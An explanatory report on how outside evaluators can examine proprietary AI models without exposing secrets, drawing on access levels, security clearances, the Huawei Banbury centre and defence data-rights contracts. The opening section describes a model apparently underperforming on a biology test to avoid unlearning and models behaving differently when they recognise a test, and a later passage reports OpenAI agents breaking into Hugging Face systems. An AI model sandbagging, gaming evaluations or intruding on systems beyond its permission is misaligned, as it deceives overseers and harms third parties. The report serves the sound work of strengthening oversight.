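# Confidential access for outside verifiers of proprietary AI systems

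## What an outside verifier needs to see and what a developer needs to protect

Confidential access for outside verifiers is an arrangement in which people who do not work for an AI company examine parts of its systems that the company keeps secret, without the secrets getting out. Most of these systems are large language models, which produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their most capable models over the internet but keep the models on their own servers. The company that builds and owns a system is its developer, and an outside person or organisation that examines it is an evaluator. Evaluators test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for behaviour the developer did not intend, and for weaknesses in the safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external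 testing* dates the company's support for independent testing before release to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023.

An evaluator who sees only a model's replies can be misled. In March 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a biology test to see whether it would sandbag, or score below its real ability. The test came with a warning that too high a score would lead to "unlearning", a procedure that removes knowledge from a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Apollo's staff could read that text. According to eWeek's *AI Caught 'Scheming' on Ethics Test*, the reasoning in one run included a remark that doing well in biology would prevent deployment, followed by several wrong answers. It later included a passage concluding that the exercise looked like a test of ethical behaviour and that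 the answers should be correct. In one version of the test, the reasoning text mentioned an evaluation 33% of the time.

Now suppose that the evaluator can only send prompts and read replies. If the final answers are right, they don't reveal the earlier drafts. If they are wrong, several explanations fit equally well: the model never learned the biology, a filter or hidden instruction is suppressing it, or the model is underperforming because the prompt looks like a test. More prompts of the same kind will do little to tell these apart. Apollo Research warns that a model that is capable of deception and can tell a test from real use "could appear benign during evaluations, and behave differently once deployed". Apollo is an evaluator and would gain from deeper access, and its figures are ambiguous. Models that wrote no reasoning text mentioned evaluations in 1% of cases or fewer, which may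 mean that they rarely recognised a test or only that they had nowhere to mention it.

### What evaluators ask for

To understand most of the requests, a reader needs to know roughly how a language model works. The model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. When a prompt arrives, the computer turns it into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with each prompt, so they carry information about how the model is processing that prompt. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token, and repeats the process for the next.

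The simplest thing to ask for is the model's raw reasoning text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it helps an evaluator tell a refusal or an apparent failure from a real limit of ability. Evaluators also want versions of the model without safeguards. One is a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse requests. Another is the ordinary model with its classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and replies) switched off. Ordinary customers never have access to these versions, but someone who stole the model might. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, one commenter urges that auditors be able to simulate that kind of access.

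Output probabilities greatly reduce the sampling an evaluator has to do. Suppose a model produces a certain dangerous instruction once in 10,000 attempts, a rate that matters for a product with millions of users. An evaluator who draws *n* replies will see the instruction at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is 0.0001. Ten thousand replies give a 63% chance, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. With log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens), the evaluator can calculate how likely the instruction is in one pass, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. But the evaluator must know beforehand which text to score.

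With activations, an evaluator can train a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise some state of the model from its internal numbers, such as whether an answer is honest or deliberately wrong. In the biology test, a probe might flag sandbagging even if the written reasoning gave no hint of it. The probe might also err, because the evaluator has to train it on cases where the truth is already clear and then trust it on others. Gradients measure how much a small change in each input or weight would change the output. They let an evaluator search methodically for inputs that defeat the safeguards instead of guessing.

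Fine-tuning briefly continues a model's training on data the evaluator chooses, which changes the weights. If a little extra training turns a failing biology score into a passing one, the model probably already had the ability, though fine-tuning can also teach new abilities. A malicious user who could fine-tune the model would get the same result in either case, and Charnock and colleagues value the technique because it gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

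Other requests concern how the developer made the model. Training data help an evaluator infer which dangerous subjects the model may have learned and whether the developer's filters kept them out. Checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training, show when a behaviour appeared. The case for checkpoints grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final model could have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. A companion post, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), sets out four claims that a developer should be able to support, including that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer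 and that the model never attempted subversion during internal use. Evaluators cannot check either of these two claims from the model's replies.

Evaluators also ask for things outside the model: the system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before the user's words), the tools the model can use, the results of the company's own tests, and records from its monitoring systems. For incidents, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, proposes to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The interviews may be the most valuable of these, because evaluators can only request documents they suspect exist. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says of employees, "They help you find your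 blind spots," in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add governance records and the allocation of computing power in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reasoning that risk comes from the company's practices as well as its models.

Few evaluations need the whole inventory. NTIA observes that the access an evaluator needs depends on the question, and that inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully. Every evaluation needs time, though. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator could hardly read extensive training records in that time, let alone design a new test around them.

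### What developers guard

Developers most need to protect their model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other hardware without filters or monitoring and can fine-tune away its refusals, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The thief also gains the results of the developer's entire investment in research and training for free.

A model's architecture is how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Training methods include the ways a developer selects and cleans data, generates synthetic data and trains a model for safety. A rival who learned these details could avoid many failed experiments. Architecture and training methods are also harder to protect than weights. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers deduced details of a model's size and architecture from the log-probabilities it returned, and people can remember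 a training method after they leave the company. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who say OpenAI and Anthropic worry that evaluators working inside the company could carry proprietary information to competitors.

Customer data belong to people who never agreed to an evaluation. NTIA gives the example of a lending system, where a test for discrimination might expose loan applicants' personal records. Unreleased models raise a commercial concern because they show rivals what is coming and when. They also raise a security concern because their safeguards may be unfinished. A dishonest evaluator with a helpful-only version could use it to plan a cyberattack.

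Developers also need to protect hazardous information. Transcripts of safety tests may contain details about specific pathogens, prompts that defeat the safeguards, or the exact thresholds at which filters trigger. A leak would harm the public, so even the company's harshest critics have a reason to keep this information confidential. Evaluators also have secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point to held-out test sets, which contain questions that the developer must not see in advance. A developer who had them could train its next model on the answers, making the model's score nearly meaningless.

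Confidential access is difficult mainly because verifiers need to see some of the same information that developers need to protect. A detailed breakdown of the training data, for example, shows an evaluator what dangerous material the model was trained on, but it also shows a competitor how to assemble a dataset. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the London defence institute RUSI, divides the risks of access into seven categories, from theft of the model to accidental exposure. It describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators lack the information to do their work.

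### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Debates about access used to lack common terms. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three types of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only query the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of internal signals. White-box access is full access to the system, including activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. They combine these types with the information and time given to an evaluator to define three Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

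| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and replies, raw reasoning text, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, a switch for the filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom training objective; direct access to the filters |
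| Information | System prompt, topics in and out of the training data, assertions about internal tests, design of the filters | Tool configurations and run-time settings, detailed description of internal test methods | Breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, safety datasets, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
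| A test it permits | Compare the biology scores of the ordinary and the helpful-only model | Fine-tune on biology questions and see whether the score jumps | Run a probe for sandbagging on the activations during the test |

The biology test shows what an evaluator can learn at each access level. A gap between the two scores at AL1 reveals that safeguards were suppressing an ability. If both versions score badly, a jump after fine-tuning at AL2 suggests an ability that neither showed. At AL3 the evaluator can also use a latent-space attack, which alters the model's activations instead of the prompt's wording, to see whether the missing answers emerge. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for going deeper than black-box testing because latent risks may show only in a model's internals. Experiments would have to show how much more such tests find in practice.

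Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. They place AL1 at current best practice and AL2 at the state of the art, and consider AL2 clearly within the reach of leading companies. Since they worked from public information, private arrangements may have gone further. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a proprietary model. By November OpenAI had hired Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyse model internals, though thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the work to contracting for OpenAI.

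The same label can mean different access in different papers. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but place raw reasoning text and system prompts at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place them at AL1. Hurel and colleagues also include the weights themselves in AL3, which Charnock and colleagues do not. This is a large difference, because an evaluator can read activations and gradients through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A third scheme, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL) of Brundage and colleagues, grades how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve rather than how much access the auditor has.

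A developer also cannot simply substitute one kind of access for another. Charnock and colleagues note that some vulnerabilities, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), remain very hard to find from prompts and replies even if the evaluator has the full training data. Extra information helps little if the evaluator has only three days to read it.

### Between disclosure and the developer's word

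Defence and space agencies have an older form of outside checking called independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a team technically, managerially and financially separate from the builders checks their software. Verification establishes whether the software meets its specification, and validation establishes whether it does what its users need. Technical separation means that the checkers form their own understanding of the system and choose their own methods. Managerial separation means that they decide what to examine and when, and financial separation means that the builders do not control their budget. This separation does not prevent the checkers from seeing the builders' confidential work. Evaluators of AI systems often have neither full access to such work nor full separation from the developer. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence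 the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that involves non-public information.

A developer could end most disputes over access by publishing the model's weights, but then anyone, including rivals and attackers, could probe its activations or fine-tune it, and the release could not be undone. Giving the weights privately to an evaluator avoids publication but creates a second copy outside the developer's control, which is only as secure as the evaluator's least secure computer. Refusing access protects the developer's secrets but leaves the public to rely on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check "their own homework".

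The usual solution is an intermediary. Apollo Research proposes that an independent third party review the sensitive internals and report only the conclusion. This still requires trust, since the developer must now trust the evaluator with its secrets, and the public must trust that the evaluator saw enough and could speak freely. There are five competing views on how to earn that trust.

One approach relies on trusted people. Governments have long vetted defence contractors' staff, certified their premises and bound them by contract, and AI evaluators could work under similar rules. Another approach places evaluators inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, announces a four-month stay by six Apollo staff at OpenAI. Advocates of structured access would keep evaluators outside and give them an interface that allows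 chosen operations but withholds the model itself. Engineers and cryptographers would rather rely on technology, either a secure enclave (a hardware-protected area of a computer designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents) or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Others would make access a legal right, as the EU's Digital Services Act does by requiring very large online platforms to open data to researchers.

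## Clearing the people and accrediting the rooms

Governments that show secrets to defence contractors investigate the contractors' staff, inspect the rooms where they work and make disclosure a crime. If AI evaluation worked this way, evaluators who had passed a government investigation could see almost anything a developer holds, but only in a guarded room.

The argument for this model is that each safeguard makes up for a weakness in another. An investigation can turn away applicants with hidden debts or foreign contacts before they see anything. A room without phones or outside network connections stops a careless employee from losing a file and slows down a dishonest one trying to copy a large amount of data. Nobody can search a person's memory, so the threat of prison has to deter people from disclosing what they remember. With all of this in place, the owner of a secret has less reason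 to withhold parts of it, and a cleared examiner can read the whole file, including what an interface or a redacted report would leave out.

Some tests are also impossible without clearance. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, and therefore dangerous, a tester has to know how such weapons work. Governments classify much of that knowledge, so an uncleared evaluator could not grade the answers.

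### How a US firm gets to see a classified program

A small American company that wants to examine the software of a classified program cannot apply for clearance on its own. According to National Security Law Firm's *How Facility Security Clearance Actually Works*, the government grants clearances only where a classified need exists. A sponsor, either a government agency or a cleared contractor, must first confirm that the company needs access for particular work.

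The sponsor's request starts a review of the company. A facility clearance applies to the company rather than its building, and means that the government accepts that the company may handle classified information up to a certain level. The industrial security rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, governs the process. *NISPOM in 2026* (2026), a guide for employers of cleared staff, dates the rule's conversion from a manual into a binding federal rule to February 2021. Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the company must identify its senior management official and appoint a facility security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. Both appointees must be employees and US citizens. The company then submits all three people, and any other key managers the government names, for investigation.

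The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which reviews most defence contractors, also examines who controls the firm, including foreign shareholdings, the board's powers and voting arrangements. A foreign-owned company can still qualify, but it has to limit the owner's influence. Under a special security agreement, for example, a foreign parent may be represented on the board while cleared American directors control access to classified work. The government considers further measures if such a company needs the most sensitive categories of information. An AI evaluator with a foreign parent or large foreign investors would have to go through this process before its staff could see classified material.

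The employees who will do the work need their own personnel clearances. They fill out a long questionnaire about their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Investigators check the answers, and an official called an adjudicator decides whether to accept the risk. *NISPOM in 2026* gives the price of an investigation as $735 for a Secret clearance and $6,240 for Top Secret. Both are small compared with the cost of testing an advanced AI model.

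The wait is a harder problem. According to the latest DCSA figures for defence contractors, reported by the recruitment and news site ClearanceJobs, an initial Top Secret clearance takes 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, divided into 21, 59 and 117. In both cases, more than half of the wait comes after the investigation ends. Both waits have also grown. For the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, counting the fastest 90% of cases.

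Official reports can make the process look much quicker. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives averages of 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret, but these cover only the investigation. The council's figures for the whole process include many military recruits, so they are a poor guide to what contractors face, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains. Jones found in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council had printed 104 days for Secret clearances in one report and 92 for the same quarter in the next, without mentioning the change. The contractor figures are the relevant ones for an evaluation company.

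A clearance alone does not give a person access to a document. Whoever holds the document must also decide that the person needs it for their current work, a condition called need-to-know. An engineer with Top Secret clearance who checks a missile's guidance software is not entitled to see the design of its warhead. If an AI company applied the same condition, an evaluator of biological risks could see how the company filtered biology texts out of its training data, but not its plans for the next product.

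Accrediting the room is the last step. Intelligence Community Directive 705 governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the most closely guarded rooms, which hold information about intelligence sources and methods. An accrediting official approves the plans and inspects the finished room. The standards cover soundproofing, locks, alarms and entry control, and visitors leave their phones outside. Under Part 117, less sensitive classified material can stay in approved safes or locked areas. Afterwards the company must inspect its own security at least once a year, and a senior manager must certify the result to the government in writing.

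Everyone with access signs a nondisclosure agreement, and under the Espionage Act a person who wilfully passes defence information to someone not entitled to it can go to prison for up to ten years. Leaks still happen. Edward Snowden, who gave National Security Agency (NSA) documents to journalists in 2013, held a Top Secret clearance, and so did Jack Teixeira, who posted military intelligence in an online chat group a decade later. Both men maintained computer systems, which let them reach files they had no need to read. Their cases suggest that need-to-know is the weakest part of the model, because an administrator's technical access can easily be wider than the job requires.

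### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The defence model normally protects the state's own secrets. Its closest precedent for protecting a company's secrets comes from British telecoms. Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment, wanted to sell to British operators, and the government feared that the equipment might contain hidden access for the Chinese state or flaws that any attacker could use. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) began work in 2010 to address these concerns. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes it as a facility in Banbury, Oxfordshire, belonging to Huawei's British subsidiary. Its staff held British security clearances, were paid by Huawei and read the source code of Huawei's products, which companies normally never show to customers.

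Huawei relied on staff vetted by the British state not to pass its code to anyone, and Britain relied on people on Huawei's payroll to report what they found. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that a centre run by Huawei was vouching for Huawei. The government then set up an oversight board in 2014. A senior official of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired it with a Huawei executive as his deputy, and it reported every year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser. Outside auditors checked the centre's independence. According to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, Ernst & Young found no major concern in the audit for the 2020 report, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects British networks, judged that the centre's technical ability had improved.

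Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into the binary code that equipment runs. The examiners in Banbury read the source, but British operators installed the binaries. To check that the two match, an examiner has to compile the source again and compare the result with the installed file. The files often differ even without tampering, because the output depends on the compiler's version and settings, and on details such as the date and the names of folders on the machine. Unless the manufacturer controls all of these, an examiner cannot tell a harmless difference from an inserted backdoor. The board reported in 2018 that Huawei's build process did not allow this comparison with confidence, so the centre could not be sure that the code it had examined was the code in British networks.

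The same gap can occur in AI testing. A developer may give evaluators one version of a model and sell another, with a different system prompt, different filters or a further round of training. Even a cleared evaluator in an accredited room would need proof that the two versions match, and that proof has to come from the developer's technical systems.

The examiners found poor engineering. The 2019 report described one product whose software contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which makes it very hard to tell whether a known flaw has been fixed everywhere. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. The 2020 report discussed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*, and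 the board said it had seen nothing to make it confident that Huawei could complete its repairs. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* reported that a year later the board found "no overall improvement" in three years.

The centre was effective at finding faults, including some that an outsider with only the finished equipment would have struggled to document, but it had no power to make Huawei repair them. Its findings also did not settle whether Huawei could stay in British networks. In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new US sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips on which earlier assessments relied. The evidence that the centre kept Huawei's code secret is encouraging but indirect. Huawei kept the centre open for more than a decade, which it would have had less reason to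 do if its code were leaking, though it also needed British customers.

After 2021, the public could no longer follow the centre's work. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to stop publishing the annual report on that work, although the centre continued to operate.

### Cleared testers of AI models

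Government staff with clearances already test AI models. In the most fully described case, experts from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic. From April 2024 they tried to draw dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so a model used on one has to be hosted there. The developer therefore accepts another copy of its weights, though one much better protected than it would be in an ordinary evaluator's office.

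Anthropic says in *Nuclear Safeguards for AI* that it and NNSA began to develop safeguards together after a year of testing. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes the process. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that a conversation might be about building a weapon, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. The partners tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts so they did not have to use customers' conversations, and NNSA checked the classifier's results. The classifier was 96% accurate in testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

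A few hundred invented prompts cannot show how often the classifier errs on real traffic, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could flag innocent conversations. The collaboration did not, however, require Anthropic to learn how a weapon works or NNSA to learn how Anthropic trains its models. NNSA could share a list of indicators that conveyed enough classified knowledge to be useful but, in its judgement, revealed nothing it had to protect. Such a list may be harder to write for a question like whether a model is deceiving its developer, because no agency already has the answers.

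The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, does broader testing. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, and Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft signed an agreement with it as well.

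The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, expanded the intelligence agencies' role. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to other trusted partners. That access comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider threats, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company submitted its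 Astra model and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Developers' willingness to take part is evidence for this approach. They have given government testers unreleased systems with the safeguards removed, which they rarely give to anyone else. They may do so because they trust the protections, or because refusing a government is awkward.

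### Commercial secrets and state penalties

The defence model works less well when the secrets belong to a company. The US government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so the Espionage Act does not protect an AI developer's training methods just because losing them would hurt the company. Stealing a trade secret is still a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, and a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without authority can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year. But a prosecutor in a theft case has to prove that the accused meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the theft would harm the owner. An evaluator who joins a rival company and avoids an experiment that she knows will fail would be very hard to prosecute.

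Clearance investigators ask whether a foreign power could recruit or blackmail the applicant, but seldom whether the applicant will next work for the developer's main competitor. An honest, solvent and loyal machine-learning researcher could pass easily and still be the person a developer would least want reading its training records. A scheme for AI evaluators would therefore have to add rules on outside investments and later employment, along with the nondisclosure contracts that companies already use. The Banbury centre could rely on both kinds of control, because the state had vetted its staff and Huawei employed them.

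Clearance is also slow. A company that began clearing its staff on the day a developer offered a model under the executive order would wait about 243 days for Top Secret, eight times as long as the access period. Governments can avoid this delay by using people who already have clearances, as they do now, but this limits the field to agencies and established contractors. Non-citizens cannot normally hold a US clearance, and the exception, a limited access authorization, is rare and does not extend to Top Secret. Many people with the rarest skills in AI evaluation work at universities or come from other countries. In defence, the people who understand a weapon best are mostly cleared already because the state paid for its development, whereas private companies and universities developed modern AI largely in the open.

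To get round part of this problem, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, recommends in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the government appoint its federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and the Lincoln Laboratory at MIT, as assessors for the NSA's programme. These centres already have cleared staff and secure facilities, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. They would also provide a second opinion, because the director of the NSA currently has authority over both the standard and the verdict on each model. The proposal would make cleared testing more independent, but foreign and uncleared academic experts would still be excluded.

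Secrecy about the material can also apply to the results. The administration finished its testing framework in August 2026 and has kept it confidential, and CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies need publish results or even say who took part. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends this secrecy by arguing that the science of testing is too young for there to be much worth hiding, and that the real use of early access is to give the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which it would keep private anyway. That is a reasonable account of what the government gains, but it gives the public no grounds for believing that a model is safe.

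The Commerce Department's centre has moved in the same direction. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and has been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some observers told AP that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence, while critics feared that officials might soften or suppress its findings.

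Classified testing can be more open than this. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, for which the government has long published the thresholds that trigger a review, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests that officials could do the same for AI by listing the capabilities that bring a model into the programme. Huawei's overseers went further and published their conclusions. In annual reports from 2018 to 2021, they said that the company's software was badly made, without publishing its code.

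## Writing access into contracts: government data rights and nondisclosure terms

Even a fully cleared examiner cannot read software until the company that owns it hands it over. American defence and space agencies usually secure that handover in the purchase contract. Data rights are the permissions the government gains in that contract to use, copy and pass on the contractor's software and technical documents.

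An agency is better placed to negotiate access before it awards a contract, when several companies are usually competing for it. The agency can ask each company what it will deliver and weigh the answers when it chooses. After the award, one company has the software and the agency needs it. Under the defence rules, the company must negotiate if the agency later wants more rights in software developed with private money, but it may refuse every offer. An early agreement also lets engineers know that a checker will want source code, build instructions and test records, so they can store these in usable form as they work instead of reconstructing them years later.

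In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found seven Army and Air Force systems, including the F-22 fighter and the Stryker armoured vehicle, whose maintenance plans the services could not freely change because they lacked rights in technical data. Officials named decisions made during the original purchase as a main cause of these limits. These cases concerned repairs, but an outside verifier who needs the same drawings or code would run into the same problem.

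### Rights that follow the money

Defence contracts follow the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds to the general Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Clause 252.227-7013, *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), covers recorded technical information such as drawings and specifications. Clause 252.227-7014, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), covers software that the contractor does not sell to the public. Under both, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid for development.

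| Category | Who paid | What the government may do | Who outside government may see the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government alone | Anything, including publication | Anyone |
| Government-purpose rights | Both | Anything except commercial use, normally for five years; after that, anything | Firms doing government work, including rival bidders, once bound to secrecy |
| Limited rights (technical data) | The contractor alone | Use it internally, but not to manufacture the item | Support contractors, emergency repairers and, for some data, foreign governments |
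| Restricted rights (software) | The contractor alone | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups, modify it | Support contractors, emergency repairers and firms that fix or adapt the software |

The test applies to the smallest practicable part of a program. If a company wrote one subroutine with its own money and the government paid for the rest, the company can restrict only that subroutine. Software here includes source code, design details and algorithms, but not user manuals or operating instructions. The government gets unlimited rights in any manuals or instructions the contract calls for.

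A right to use software is of little use without a copy, so the contract must also list the code as a deliverable and set a delivery date. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* requires contracting officers, who sign for the government, to specify such deliverables in advance and, where practicable, have bidders price each one separately. Contracting officers may not require a bidder to give up further rights in privately funded software as a condition of winning, but they can consider how restrictions on that software would affect the government.

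A company that wants to restrict the government's use of its software must say so in its offer, naming the software, the category of restriction and the reason, which is nearly always private funding. On delivery it marks the software with a standard notice called a legend. The restricted-rights legend identifies the contract and the owner, and requires anyone outside government who receives the software to notify the owner promptly. Every copy, even of a few lines, must carry the same legend.

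If a company delivers software without restrictive markings, the government presumes that it has unlimited rights. The company has six months to ask for a correction, must show that the omission was an accident, and cannot hold the government responsible for anything the government released in the meantime. These rules give companies a strong reason to mark more than they should, but a contracting officer who has reasonable grounds can challenge a marking and, if it proves unjustified, remove it at the company's expense.

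Since 1 February 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has told its contracting officers to use clause 252.227-7989 in new contracts. The clause merges 7013 and 7014 and keeps the four categories. The law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) describes this as a first phase, with formal rulemaking to follow, so the clause numbers may change again.

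Civilian agencies have used a different clause, FAR 52.227-14, which has no government-purpose category. On 18 September 2026 the council that writes the FAR proposed replacing much of the civilian system with one modelled on the defence rules. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) lists the main new clause as 52.227-26 and the comment deadline as 19 October. The clause number is provisional because the council is considering renumbering every clause, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul*.

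### The covered Government support contractor

Foster Garvey's *DoD Adopts Final Rules* explains that a company the US Department of Defense hired to oversee or advise on a program once could not see another contractor's limited-rights data or restricted-rights software, except in a few situations such as emergency repairs. This kept firms hired to check a program's software from the files they most needed. Congress created a further exception in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2010. vLex's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplements* reprints the wording, which lets a support contractor use such data "for the sole purpose of furnishing independent and impartial advice or technical assistance" to the government. The department applied the same exception to software and called the firms that qualify "covered Government support contractors".

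To qualify, a firm needs a government contract whose primary purpose is independent advice or technical help in managing a program, rather than building part of the system. It also must not be affiliated with the prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract), a first-tier subcontractor (one the prime contractor hired directly), or a direct competitor of either. The test gives less protection to suppliers further down the chain. If a small company two tiers down wrote the most valuable algorithm, a firm affiliated with that company's main rival could still qualify.

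The firm's contract must then contain a secrecy clause. Until 2026 this was 252.227-7025, *Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information* (2025), and new defence contracts use its successor, 252.227-7994. Under the 2025 text, the firm may use the software only to advise the government on that program, and may not use it to compete for any contract, public or private. It must take all reasonable steps to protect the software and bind its employees to the same terms before they see it. It must also make sure the owner knows about the access within 30 days of first access.

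The owner cannot veto a firm that qualifies. It can require the firm to sign a nondisclosure agreement, but that agreement may contain only the restrictions already in the clause unless both sides accept more. For example, an owner could ask for a two-year ban on the firm's engineers working in the owner's industry, and the firm could refuse. The department dropped a plan to make firms give contracting officers copies of these agreements on request (Federal Register, 2013), so the owner is the party most likely to know and enforce their terms.

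Normally only the parties to a contract can sue over a breach, and the owner is not a party to the contract between the government and the support firm. The clause therefore makes the owner a third-party beneficiary, meaning that the promise was made for the owner's benefit and the owner can enforce it in court. If the firm leaks the code, the owner can sue the firm or anyone the firm gave it to. In return, the owner gives up any claim against the government for an authorised release. The government can also seek civil or criminal penalties, and the firm must cover the government's costs if someone sues over a leak.

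These terms deter firms better than they deter individuals. An owner that finds its code in a competitor's product has evidence to take to court. But a lawsuit over a method that an engineer only remembers would be as hard to win as a prosecution, and the rule doesn't limit where she may work next.

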